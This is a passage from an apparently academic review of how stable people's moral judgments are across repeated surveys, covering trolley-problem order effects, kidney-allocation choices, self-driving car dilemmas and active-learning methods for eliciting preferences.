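Sacrificial dilemmas are supposed to be difficult, so people might waver on them more than on ordinary moral questions. Rehren (2020) tested this in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, a master's thesis from the same project. He compared the dilemmas with general moral statements from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a standard psychological survey. One statement is that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. The data on the statements came from a panel study of 127 people by Hatemi, Crabtree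 and Smith.

| Questions | Time between answers | Average share who changed sides |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrificial dilemmas, first interval | 6–8 days | 14% |
| Sacrificial dilemmas, second interval | 6–8 days | 12% |
| General moral statements, first interval | About 2.5 years | 13–20%, depending on the topic |
| General moral statements, second interval | About 1 year | 10–15%, depending on the topic |

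Rehren concludes that the dilemmas are not unusual. The different time gaps weaken that conclusion, because people reversed about as many dilemma judgments in a week as answers to moral statements in a year or more. Dilemma judgments may be less stable than answers to moral statements. Alternatively, most of the instability in moral answers may appear within days, with only slow growth afterwards. If a person with fixed weights answers with some randomness, as in the logit model, two answers are as likely to differ after a week as after a year. Separating these explanations would require asking the same people both kinds of question at the same intervals.

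Both kinds of question in the thesis are moral, so it cannot show whether moral answers are less stable than others. The closest comparison comes from environmental economics, where researchers use choice experiments to estimate how much people value things like landscapes or beaches. As in the kidney surveys, respondents choose between options that differ on several features, but one feature is usually a cost to the respondent.

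Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012) asked people in central Germany to choose between plans for onshore wind power and repeated the same five questions eleven months later. Respondents made the same choice 59% of the time. In a similar test on the value of natural areas, Schaafsma, Brouwer, Liekens and de Nocker (2014) found that people made the same choice 57% of the time after a year. In Study Two, two answers from the same person on the most divided kidney pair agreed about 80% of the time.

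These percentages make the environmental answers look much less stable than they are. The wind-power questions had three options, so two random guesses would agree a third of the time, compared with half the time for a choice between two patients. One can correct for this by rescaling agreement so that guessing counts as 0% and perfect repetition as 100%. On this scale, the wind-power choices reach about 38% and the most divided kidney pair about 60%. This assumes that guessers pick all the options equally often, and the kidney figure would probably have been lower if the question had been repeated after eleven months instead of two weeks.

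So the available figures do not show that moral answers are less stable than answers about wind farms, and the kidney answers may well be more stable. Economists have known about this problem for longer. *Stability of willingness-to-pay for coastal management*, a choice experiment on beach erosion with two retests over six months, notes that most valuation studies collect data only once, and that those that ask twice generally find significant differences in people's preferences. In *Choice consistency and preference stability in test-retests of discrete choice experiment*, Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet surveyed the same people three times over two years and found that they repeated their choices more often when they felt certain about them.

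Liebe and colleagues also warn against treating each changed choice as a failure, because the models used to analyse such experiments assume that choices are partly random. They therefore also compared the estimates from the two surveys. The underlying model differed between the surveys, but the estimated willingness to pay differed significantly for only one attribute. That may be good enough for an economist who wants an average value for a landscape. It is less reassuring if a machine is to follow one person's judgment about one pair of patients, because a changed answer would give the kidney to a different patient.

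### No retest of the car dilemmas

None of these studies repeated a self-driving car dilemma, and Boerstler and colleagues warn that they might have found very different results for cars. Data from the Moral Machine can't show how often people change their answers, because its visitors almost never saw the same dilemma twice.

In the kidney results, people nearly always repeated their choice when almost everyone agreed, and did so less often as opinion became more divided. As a rough guess, dilemmas that set humans against pets might produce few changed answers, and dilemmas about fitness or social status considerably more. The kidney pair with a majority closest to the Moral Machine's three in four for sparing the young had an instability of 12%, but it would be rash to apply a figure from one pair to millions of car dilemmas.

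Results from sacrificial dilemmas may apply better to car dilemmas than to kidney questions. Boerstler and colleagues doubted that they would carry over to kidney questions, because a sacrificial dilemma asks whether someone should act or stand by, while a kidney question asks which of two actions to take. Many car dilemmas also offer a choice between acting and not acting, since the car can swerve or stay on course. But the people who judged the gas leak and the surgeon were judging a human being rather than a machine, could answer "neither", and did not have to compare a doctor with a criminal or a baby with a dog.

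Researchers could answer this question with a far smaller survey than the Moral Machine. The first kidney survey measured instability to within a few percentage points with 52 people and six repeated questions. Researchers could similarly show several hundred people a fixed set of car dilemmas, mixed with random ones, in two or three sessions. For half of the participants, the two groups in each repeated dilemma would keep the same positions on the screen. Comparing the two halves would show how many of the changed answers were due to the screen layout.

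## Effects of question order, wording and advice

Many features of a survey can change an answer while the dilemma stays the same, including the side of the screen on which a patient appears. It helps to distinguish three influences. The first is the order of questions. Maria may judge Ann and Ben differently after she has judged a very heavy drinker. The second is the layout or wording of a single question, such as whether it mentions the patient who will live or the one who will die. The third is information she receives during the survey, for example that most doctors would choose Ben. New information can clearly give her a good reason to change her answer, but it is more controversial whether the order of questions alone can.

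### Detecting an order effect

Comparing people who saw the dilemmas in different orders isolates the effect of order only if the orders were assigned at random. The groups should then hold similar views on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the order. However, the comparison measures only the net shift. If judging one case first pushes as many people towards an option as away from it, the two groups' totals will match and the researcher will find no effect, even though the order changed individual choices.

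Another approach is to shuffle the questions separately for each participant. Suppose 70% of people who have already judged the heavy drinker choose Ann over Ben, compared with 50% of people who have not. If half of the participants see each order, the overall result will be 60%. Shuffling avoids the bias of having everyone judge the heavy drinker first, but 60% describes neither group. And if a model is fitted to Maria's answers alone, the weights it assigns her will still include the effect of the order she saw.

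### Trolley problems in two orders

The classic order experiments use the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the boxcar's path. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave such scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, and found order effects of similar size in all three.

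The same researchers ran a second study for *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order. In Drop, someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. The scale ran from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"), with 4 as neutral.

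| Scenario | Average rating when first | Average rating when second | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

On average, people who saw Switch first rated diverting the boxcar as mildly good, and people who saw it second rated it as very slightly bad. The average over both orders was 3.7, which is what researchers would have found if they had shuffled the question order.

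Participants were also more likely to give Switch and Push the same rating when Push came first (45%) than when Switch came first (24%). In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, a blog post about the earlier study, Schwitzgebel (2012) explains the asymmetry roughly as follows. People who start with Push condemn it and then condemn Switch to match, whereas people who start with Switch approve of it but still condemn Push. If kidney questions work the same way, a clear case could shift answers to a divisive one more than the other way round.

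Neither expertise nor reflection visibly reduced the order effects. Philosophers showed about the same effects as the other participants, and the study was large enough to detect even a small difference between the groups. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. That shift was larger than the one among the remaining philosophers, though the difference could be due to chance. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also told half of all participants to think about different versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long, but the order affected them just as much.

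Two in five of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion on the trolley problem before the study, but the order effects among them were no smaller than among the rest. Asking people whether their minds are made up may therefore be a poor way to screen for respondents whose answers do not depend on order.

Whether order affects the principles people endorse is less certain. In the 2012 study, philosophers judged the cases and then said whether they accepted the Doctrine of the Double Effect, which holds that using someone's death as a means to save others is worse than causing it as a side effect. This principle would justify approving of Switch and condemning Push. Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of philosophers accepted it after seeing Switch first, compared with 46% after seeing Push first. When the researchers also arranged a second pair of scenarios to shift opinion in the same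 direction, the gap widened to 70% against 28%. In the 2015 study, order again affected judgments about Switch, but the effect on principles did not reappear, with 59% accepting the doctrine when Switch came first and 62% when it came second.

### "Saved" and "die"

The 2015 study also tested wording with a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. In it, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. Half of the participants read that Program A saves 200 people for certain, while Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. The other half read that 600 people will die under Program A, and that under Program B there is a one-in-four chance that nobody will die. The outcomes are the same in both versions, and both programs save 200 people on average.

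On the first problem of this kind, 32% of philosophers chose the risky program when the outcomes were described as people saved, and 79% chose it when they were described as people dying. The figures for the other participants were 43% and 83%. Each participant then judged a similar disaster with the opposite wording, and this time preferences were closer to an even split. The effect of the wording therefore depended partly on the order.

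Some of the shift could be rational if people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe program look better than intended. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation because it predicts the same pattern on the second problem, and because experts on framing presumably knew that the numbers were meant to be exact. They allow that some other reading might make the answers reasonable.

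### Order in ordinary choice experiments

Question order also affects judgments that don't involve killing. Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012), in *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, found robust evidence of order effects in a large choice experiment on improvements to tap water. They distinguished effects of position (how far into the survey a question comes) from effects of precedent (which questions came before it). Showing some respondents the choice tasks in advance changed the pattern of the order effects but did not eliminate them.

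The influence of earlier questions is harder to control than the effect of a question's position in a survey. Designers can reduce fatigue by asking fewer questions, but every question after the first still follows another. Day and Pinto Prades, in *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments*, found that the particular order of tasks matters, as well as a task's place in the sequence. Earlier questions can have an effect even if they don't ask for a choice. *Distal order effects in stated preference surveys* traces order effects in an online climate policy survey to attitude questions that people answered before they valued anything. Opening a kidney allocation survey by asking how much drinking should count might therefore influence the choices that follow.

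### Perspective and time pressure in car dilemmas

Visitors to the Moral Machine judged as observers and could take as long as they liked. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) adapted its pictures to test whether perspective or time pressure affects people's choices. In the first study, a self-driving car had to kill either one pedestrian or its one passenger, and participants chose what the car should be programmed to do. The researchers randomly assigned them to imagine themselves as the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer, and gave them either 5 or 30 seconds to answer.

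| Condition | Share who sacrificed the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Imagined being the pedestrian | 22.8% |
| Imagined being an observer | 30.7% |
| Imagined being the passenger | 32.4% |
| Five seconds to answer | 21.5% |
| Thirty seconds to answer | 36.5% |

People gave only modestly more weight to the life they imagined as their own. Those who imagined being the passenger answered almost exactly as observers did, and about two in three still sacrificed the passenger. In all six online studies, people were more likely to sacrifice the pedestrian when they imagined being the passenger than when they imagined being the pedestrian, and the difference was statistically clear in four.

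This result is relevant to the conflict between approving of self-sacrificing cars and refusing to buy one. Participants said how a car should act, not which car they would buy, and imagining themselves as passengers hardly changed their answers. Imagining being in the car may be a weak substitute for actually riding in it, so the result does not show that real passengers would judge as impartially as observers.

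Time pressure appeared to have a larger effect, lowering the odds of sacrificing the pedestrian by 54% to 76% in the first four studies. Frank and colleagues infer that people favour the pedestrian when they decide quickly and intuitively, and come closer to valuing the two lives equally when they deliberate.

The way the researchers excluded participants weakens this inference. The software let people overrun the timer, so in the first study they excluded anyone in the five-second group who took seven seconds or more, and anyone in the thirty-second group who took less than seven. This removed about a quarter of the participants and partly undid the random assignment, because one group kept only its quick respondents and the other only its slow ones. If quick people tend to favour pedestrians anyway, some of the 15-point gap reflects that tendency rather than the time limit. Comparing all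 participants by their assigned group would avoid the problem, although it would probably understate the effect of time.

In their second study, Frank and colleagues reversed the default, so that the car would kill its passenger unless it swerved into the pedestrian, and found no clear difference in people's answers. Car designers who consult the public must still decide whose point of view respondents should take and how long they should think. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, also compared perspectives and concluded that turning public opinion into decision algorithms is difficult.

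### False feedback from a supposed AI

What people are told about themselves can also influence their choices. In three experiments reported in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Chan, Doyle and colleagues gave people randomly chosen assessments of their moral values and falsely told them that an AI had produced the assessments. People then chose which of two patients would get a kidney. In every pair, one patient would live longer after the transplant and the other had more dependent children. The researchers measured how often each person chose the patient who would live longer.

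In the first experiment, 91 people judged ten pairs, read a message saying they cared a lot about either life expectancy or dependants, and then judged the same pairs again in a new order. Neither message shifted choices toward the factor it named. Each group's overall answers were nearly identical before and after, so there was also no sign of a general drift during this very simple survey. Individuals may still have changed their answers in opposite directions.

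Chan and colleagues suspected that people had already settled on a rule during the first ten pairs, so in the next two experiments they gave participants the assessment before any kidney choices. In the second experiment, the assessment followed a short questionnaire on which it could plausibly have been based. In the third, some participants read that the assessment came from a test by "expert psychologists".

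| Assessment | Second experiment: average share choosing longer life | Third experiment: average share choosing longer life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI: "cares more about life expectancy" | 56% | 45% |
| AI: "cares more about dependants" | 40% | 42% |
| Psychologists: "cares more about life expectancy" | not tested | 60% |
| Psychologists: "cares more about dependants" | not tested | 42% |

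The evidence that the supposed AI influenced anyone is weak. The effect of its life-expectancy message fell just short of statistical significance in the second experiment (p = 0.056) and further short in the third (p = 0.15). The groups that received no assessment differed by five points between the two experiments, as much as the message's apparent effect in the third. The psychologists' life-expectancy message had a clear effect, a rise of 20 points (p < 0.001). None of the messages about dependants had a detectable effect.

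Chan and colleagues excluded people who could not recall their assessment, so those who remained had paid attention to it. The 20-point effect may therefore overstate how much such a message would influence an ordinary respondent. "AI" also may not carry the same authority today as it did at the time of the experiments. Across four later studies of moral advice, reported in a dissertation, Wolff found no meaningful difference in how persuasive AI and human advisers were. The results need not conflict, since advising people what to do is different from telling them what kind of person they are.

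The assessments contained no facts about the patients, and chance determined whether they were true. People who changed their choices in response to them were therefore not responding to relevant information about who should get the kidney. Such shifts create a risk for any system that shows users a model of their values and then keeps learning from their choices, because an early error in the model could push later choices towards that error.

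### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

Order matters most in surveys that choose each question based on the respondent's earlier answers. Active learning does this to reduce the number of questions needed. After each answer, software updates its model of the respondent and selects the comparison likely to improve the model most. If Maria's answers already show that she strongly favours younger patients, asking her to choose between patients aged 30 and 70 who are otherwise alike would add little information. A comparison in which the older patient has three dependent children is more useful, because her answer helps to show how many years of age one child outweighs.

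In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out that active learning assumes that people's preferences are stable and don't depend on the order of questions, that the model of how a person decides is suitable, and that noise is limited. They compared two kinds of active learning with random questions to test what happens when these assumptions fail.

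Version-space active learning picks the pair of patients closest to the boundary where the fitted model would switch from one to the other. In the logit model, this pair has a utility gap near zero. But people's answers to such pairs are also the least reliable.

Bayesian active learning keeps track of many possible sets of weights and picks the pair whose answer should best distinguish between them:

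information gained = uncertainty about the answer now − average uncertainty if the weights were known

Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible. For one pair of patients, both sets predict a 50% chance of choosing A. The answer is as uncertain as a coin toss (1 bit) and would stay that uncertain if the weights were known, so asking about this pair is expected to give 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information about the weights. For another pair, one set predicts a 90% chance of A and the other 10%. This answer also has 1 bit of uncertainty, but knowing the weights would cut that to 0.47 bits, so asking is expected to give 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The Bayesian method will therefore ask about the second pair.

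Keswani and colleagues simulated respondents with random weights on 3 to 15 features and asked each up to 50 questions. They then measured how well a model fitted to the answers predicted the respondent's choices in 1,000 new pairs. To represent instability, they changed the weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some respondents narrowed to a single feature, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights.

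Before the change, both kinds of active learning predicted choices better than random questions did. What followed depended mostly on the number of features:

- With five features, the Bayesian method recovered well. When respondents simplified to their most important feature after ten questions, it overtook random questions again within about ten more. After a switch to entirely new weights, it did so within about 20.
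- With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods often did no better than random questions for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse.

Outdated answers harm every method because they stay in the data used to fit the model. In active learning, they also lead the software to select questions that would have been informative about the old weights.

Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the software used the wrong model of the respondent. Some simulated respondents followed if-then rules, such as favouring anyone over a certain age, but the software modelled their choices as a weighted sum of features. For these respondents, active learning was at best marginally better than random questions after 30 questions, and with few features it was no better or even worse. Its advantage also shrank as respondents relied on more features that were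 unavailable to the software.

The effect of noise depended on its source. If respondents had fixed weights but sometimes erred when two utilities were close, the Bayesian method beat random questions even with a lot of noise. If their weights varied from one question to the next, neither active method helped much unless the variation was small. A researcher therefore needs to know why answers vary before choosing a method, and cannot learn this by asking each question only once.

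These simulations leave out the kind of order effect that Schwitzgebel and Cushman observed. The simulated respondents changed their weights at a preset moment, regardless of the questions they had seen, but real people may change their weights because of the questions. Suppose Maria accidentally picks a heavy drinker early on. The software may then ask her several questions about drinking, which could lead her to give drinking more weight. Another person with the same initial weights who did not make that mistake would see different questions and could end up with a different model. Shuffling the questions would spread such effects across respondents at random, but active learning ties them to each person's earlier answers, so a researcher cannot isolate the effect of order by comparing sequences afterwards. Asking everyone a few fixed questions at random points in the survey would at least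 give a basis for comparison.

### Could an order effect be learning?

An order effect need not be a mistake, because an earlier case may draw attention to a reason that also applies to a later one. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Sam Rickless suggested that people who see Switch first may notice mainly that the agent diverts an existing threat, while people who have just seen Push may notice that the agent in Switch also acts and kills. Both descriptions are true, so on this view someone who judges Switch more harshly after Push has noticed something they might otherwise have overlooked.

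Some evidence suggests that learning doesn't fully explain order effects. Philosophers familiar with the trolley problem should have had little left to learn from the cases, yet they showed order effects at least as large as other participants did. In the tap-water experiment, order effects persisted among people who had seen the choices in advance. Evidence is mixed on whether people who have seen all the cases end up with similar views regardless of order, as they should if learning explains the effects. Order still affected philosophers' principles after they had judged every case in 2012, but not in 2015.

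Learning is more plausible for members of the public who have never thought about allocating kidneys. In pilot tests, Chan and colleagues found that people answered much faster after the first three pairs, and inferred that participants needed about three decisions to understand the task. *Learning how to choose* notes that economists have seen something similar. Economists have suggested starting choice experiments with a practice question because early answers are more random, but the practice question can influence later answers.

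Keswani and colleagues suggest that software could ignore some early answers, or give recent ones more weight, if researchers know that people's preferences are unstable at first. This is sensible if people are still learning the task or noticing relevant reasons. But if an earlier case has distorted their judgment of a later one, as Push may distort judgments of Switch, this would discard the unaffected answers and keep the distorted ones.

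## Why answers change

A person's answer to a repeated question can change for at least four reasons. Suppose Maria gives the kidney to Ann rather than Ben on Monday, but to Ben on Thursday.

- Carelessness. Maria did not read the details properly on one of the two days. Careless answers should be quick, and they should affect easy questions as well as hard ones.
- Noise around fixed weights. Maria weighs age, drinking and children the same way on both days, but Ann and Ben come out so close that her answer could go either way. Changes should cluster in close cases, and they should be no more common after a week than after a day.
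- Preferences formed while answering. Maria had never weighed drinking against children before the survey, and she works out her view as she goes. Her answers should vary more in early sessions than in late ones. Psychologists call this preference construction.
- A real change of mind. Maria had a settled view on Monday and then thought of a reason against it. She should switch once and keep the new answer.

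The order of a person's answers would help tell a change of mind from wavering. Someone who answers AAAAABBBBB over ten sessions has probably changed their mind, while someone who answers ABAABBABBA is probably wavering. Both have a response stability of 50%, because the measure ignores order. Researchers have therefore looked for other clues, such as how long people took and how closely matched the two patients were.

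### Haste and overload

Boerstler and colleagues found that excluding quick answers did not raise stability, although it should have if haste caused the instability. In Study Two, average stability over the six repeated pairs was 93.1% for all answers, 92.8% for answers that took at least six seconds and 92.1% for those that took at least nine.

On the controversial pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual one took longer on average:

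| Controversial pair, Study Two | Usual answer: mean (median) seconds | Other answer: mean (median) seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 (6) | 11.4 (8) |
| Second, the most evenly divided | 9.1 (6) | 13.7 (8) |
| Third | 9.1 (6) | 12.4 (8) |

This counts against haste, but less strongly against inattention in general, since someone who checks their phone for half a minute and then clicks is slow but still careless. A few long pauses can raise a mean considerably, and the medians differ by only two seconds. The comparison also mixes different people, since those who never changed their answer contribute only to the first column. If slow respondents are less stable, the columns would differ even if nobody slowed down before an unusual answer. The researchers found a weak correlation between people's average response times and their stability in Study Two (r = −0.16) and none in Study One.

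Keswani and colleagues found a similar tendency in their larger kidney survey, where people's answers were somewhat less stable on the pairs they took longer to decide. But both teams had already discarded sessions in which people failed attention checks, so carelessness may explain more of the instability in surveys without such checks.

There is little evidence that people change their answers because they lose track when the patients differ in many ways at once. In Study Two, people almost never changed their answer to one uncontroversial pair, even though it differed on all five features, just as the three controversial pairs did. Four of its five features favoured the same patient. In the larger survey, people were more stable on the two easiest pairs, which differed on all eight features, than on the middle two, which differed on only four. Conflict between the features therefore seems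 to matter more than the number of differences, but Boerstler and colleagues caution that their repeated pairs varied too little in that number to settle the question.

### Close calls

The choice between the same two patients may be close for one person and easy for another. To estimate how close each choice was for each participant, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a logit model to that person's answers and calculated the utility gap between the patients in each repeated pair. On the controversial pairs, people with larger gaps gave more stable answers (r = 0.43), with the gap accounting for about 18% of the variation in stability.

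Part of this correlation may be circular. The researchers estimated each person's weights from all of their answers, including those on repeated pairs. If someone split their answers evenly between two patients, the model would tend to give those patients similar scores, and the pair would look like a close call because the answers were unstable. Keswani and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from pairs they did not repeat. For all six repeated pairs, they still found that answers were less stable when the gap was small, so the link is probably real.

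But the inferred gap does not capture everything that makes an answer stable. In a further analysis of Study Two, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a straight line relating stability to the gap, allowing for differences between participants. On that line, average stability is 86% when the gap is zero. A person with fixed weights and logit noise would choose between the two options at random when the gap is zero, and their stability would average only about 59% over 20 repetitions. Some of the difference comes from fitting a straight line to data that include three pairs with nearly perfect stability. Some may come from people who do not add up weighted features. When Maria counted advantages, she would have chosen Ann over Ben every time, even though the best-fitting model gave them equal scores.

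If people have fixed weights and answer with some noise, most changes would be expected in close calls. The same would be true if the weights themselves moved a little. The respondent from the logit example gives −0.05 to each year of age and +0.3 to each dependent child. When she compares a 30-year-old without children to a 40-year-old with two, the older patient leads by 0.1, because the children add 0.6 and the ten extra years subtract 0.5. If she lowers the weight of a child to 0.2, the younger patient leads by 0.1. The same adjustment would not affect her choice between a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old with equal numbers of children, where the gap stays at 2.0.

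The closeness results are therefore evidence against carelessness, but they cannot distinguish between the other three explanations. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise because it varies with the difficulty of the choice. That does not follow, since noise in a logit model also reverses more answers when the choice is difficult. Boerstler and colleagues mention another possibility, that people consider the two patients in a close call equally deserving and pick either one. Their answers would then vary even though their view of the patients stayed the same.

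### Comparing models from different sessions

The repeated pairs made up only a small part of each session. To use the other answers as well, Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session. They used every model to predict the choice for all possible pairs of patients, 6,561 in Study One and 5.76 million in Study Two. They then measured model stability, which is how often two models trained on different sessions from the same person predicted the same choice.

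The study's main results come from random forests, a method in which many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data, vote on the answer. The study also used logistic regression, which works like the logit model.

| Models compared | Study One: random forests (logistic regression) | Study Two: random forests (logistic regression) |
|---|---|---|
| Different people | 75.2% (79.9%) | 73.4% (77.7%) |
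| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% (84.8%) | 79.6% (82.7%) |
| Simulated rule-follower, different sessions | 88.3% (90.3%) | 88.6% (89.3%) |

The last row is a baseline that shows how much models differ because of limited data alone. Sixty answers are too few to determine a model exactly, even for a perfectly consistent person. To measure this effect, the researchers simulated a respondent who judged the same pairs as the participants by a fixed list of rules. In Study Two, this respondent gave the kidney to the patient who had waited longer. If the patients had waited equally long, it went to the one with more elderly dependants, and if they tied on that too, to the one who would gain more years of life, and so on. Random forest models of this respondent disagreed with each other on 11 to 12% of pairs.

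Real participants fell seven to nine points below the baseline. Boerstler and colleagues take this as evidence that people change the way they decide from session to session. However, the simulated respondent never made an error. If a person's weights stayed fixed but they answered close calls inconsistently, each session's model would learn from different unrepresentative answers, and the models would agree less often. The participants' answers were certainly noisier than the simulated ones, since the random forests fitted to them were right only about 90% of the time.

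The simulated respondent was also unusually easy to model. Waiting time had four possible values in Study Two, so two randomly generated patients differed on it about three-quarters of the time, and in those cases it alone decided the choice. A person who balances all five features would be harder to model from 60 answers, even if they made no errors. A fairer baseline would be simulated people, each with one participant's estimated weights and enough noise to match that participant's response stability. If the real participants still fell below that baseline, the case that people's weights change would be much stronger.

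The table may also understate how much more consistent people are with themselves than with others. Models of the same person agreed only about six points more often than models of different people, a difference that Boerstler and colleagues find surprisingly small. But they trained the models used to compare different people on all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, and the models used to compare a person with themselves on only one session each. The additional data made the models of different people more precise. If the researchers had used single-session models for both comparisons, different people's models would probably have agreed less often, and the difference would have been larger.

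In Study Two, average agreement between a participant's own sessions ranged from 62.8% to 89.6%. The most consistent participants were about as stable as the simulated rule-follower, so the claim that people change how they decide does not hold for everyone.

Economists face the same problem when they measure a preference in two ways, for example by asking people to choose between options and by asking them to put a value on each. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) argues that researchers should test whether stable preferences plus noise could have produced both results, not just whether the results are identical. If a single person's preferences are stable, an option that they favour more than half of the time by one method should also win more than half of the time by the other. For a group whose members differ in their preferences and their noise, many combinations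 of results are compatible with stable preferences.

One could apply the condition for individuals to the kidney data, because participants who completed Study Two judged each repeated pair ten times in each of the two weeks. If someone's fixed weights lead them to choose Ann 80% of the time, there is only about a 1% chance that most of their answers will favor one patient in the first week and the other in the second. At 60%, the chance is about 21%. If people with clear majorities in both weeks often switched from one patient to the other, that would therefore show that their weights had changed.

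### Do the differences grow with time?

Keswani and colleagues provide a better test of whether weights change, because they looked at how agreement between sessions depends on the time between them. Constant noise would lower agreement equally whether the sessions were two or eight days apart.

They fitted a logistic model to each session and corrected the agreement for chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

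If two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their model stability is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (ρ = −0.12, p < 0.001). The paper's text calls this correlation positive, but the coefficient is negative and the accompanying plot shows a decline.

Constant noise around fixed weights cannot explain this decline, but the decline is small. A rank correlation of −0.12, on a scale from −1 to 1, means that knowing the time between two sessions barely helps to predict how well their models agree. Each person who completed five sessions contributes ten pairs of sessions, and if the calculation treats those pairs as independent, it overstates the certainty of the result.

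The decline in agreement may come from the first session alone, if people were still working out their preferences then and hardly changed afterwards. Only one of the four pairs of neighbouring sessions includes the first session, while the longest interval, from first to fifth, always does. Agreement would therefore be lower over the longest interval even if people had mostly settled by the second session. Comparing the second session with the third, fourth and fifth would show whether answers kept changing.

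Prediction errors offer some evidence that answers keep drifting, at least among the least stable respondents. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on one of a person's sessions and tested it on later ones. For people whose answers and models were both unstable, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was clear for models trained on the first, third or fourth session and fell just short of statistical significance for those trained on the second. Noise of a constant size would have raised the error rate by about the same amount throughout.

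### Four groups of respondents

Keswani and colleagues suspected that different people change in different ways. They divided participants into four groups by splitting them at the median of average response stability and again at the median of model stability.

To describe how these groups decided, the researchers estimated each feature's share of the influence on the predictions of each session's model, then combined the shares into one number, the entropy. It is 0 if one feature determines every prediction and about 2.08 if all eight count equally.

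| Group | People | Features used | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable answers, stable model | 147 | Few | Growing reliance on the most important feature |
| Stable answers, unstable model | 49 | Few, but more than the group above at the start | Growing reliance on the most important feature |
| Unstable answers, stable model | 55 | Many | Little change |
| Unstable answers, unstable model | 153 | Most | Large shifts in the importance of features |

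Keswani and colleagues infer three mechanisms. People with stable answers gradually simplified their decisions. People with unstable answers but a stable model kept weighing many features in much the same way. People whose answers and model were both unstable kept changing how much each feature counted. The researchers suggest that this last group may have treated each pair of patients as a new problem or answered more randomly than the others.

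These groups are products of a median split, not natural types. The split labels about half of the participants unstable, however stable they are as a whole, and it separates people just above the median from nearly identical people just below. Response stability and model stability are also positively correlated (ρ = 0.65), which is why the first and last groups are so large. The measure of model stability adds up agreement over consecutive sessions, so people who completed fewer sessions would score lower unless the researchers corrected for that.

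Some of the differences between the groups follow from how the researchers defined or measured them. As expected, feature weights shifted most among people selected for having unstable models. The measure of shift is also a running total that can only grow from one session to the next, so its strong correlation with session number in the last group (r = 0.74) is partly automatic.

Entropy is ambiguous too, because random answers can make a person's model look complex. A model fitted to 60 random answers would give small accidental weights to all eight features, so someone who clicked at random would appear to use many of them. Keswani and colleagues found that people with more complex models gave less stable answers, and they suggest that weighing many features may contribute to the instability. But noisy answers may instead produce the complex models. Consistent with this, people who were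 unstable on both measures answered faster than those with unstable answers and a stable model. Haste may therefore explain why some people were unstable on both measures, even though unusual answers to the controversial pairs in Study Two were slower on average.

### Fatigue or a settled view

The people who simplified are easier to interpret, because the entropy of their models fell over the sessions while their answers remained fairly stable. One plausible reason for simplifying is fatigue. Each session took about 22 minutes and required 60 decisions about patients with eight features, so tired participants might have saved effort by looking mainly at the feature they cared about most. If so, the early sessions are a better guide to their considered views.

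Alternatively, participants may have been forming a preference. Few people have had to decide how many years on a waiting list outweigh a dependent child. They might start by considering every feature and then find that one usually decides their choice. If so, the later sessions are a better guide to their preferences. Keswani and colleagues accept that an individual's choices alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

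Their data could still provide some evidence about the group. Sessions were about two days apart, so tired participants should have recovered in between. If fatigue explains the simplification, people should rely on fewer features towards the end of a session and return to more at the start of the next. If they have settled on a view, they should keep using the simpler approach in the next session.

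People's accounts of their own decisions offer slight evidence of fatigue. People with stable answers relied on few features but reported that more features mattered, and their ratings of each feature's influence differed most from the fitted models. Someone who had concluded that one feature should decide would probably not have rated several as influential. However, the difference between the groups was borderline (p = 0.05) and did not appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words. A feature can also matter to someone without deciding many of their choices.

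### What people say while choosing

Whether someone really changed their mind depends on their reasons, which a survey of only choices and response times doesn't record. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that instability need not worry philosophers if people revise their judgments for reasons, for example after reflecting or talking to others. They brought their participants back for a third week partly to find out whether this had happened. People who had reversed a judgment once tended to reverse it again, which fits wavering better than a lasting change of mind, at least for sacrificial dilemmas.

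The best evidence on why people change their answers about kidney allocation comes from interviews. In 2024, Keswani and colleagues asked 20 Americans to imagine serving on a hospital committee designing rules for allocating kidneys. Each person explained their reasoning aloud while judging three pairs of patients. The researchers took two of the pairs from Boerstler and colleagues' survey because people there had often changed their answers to them.

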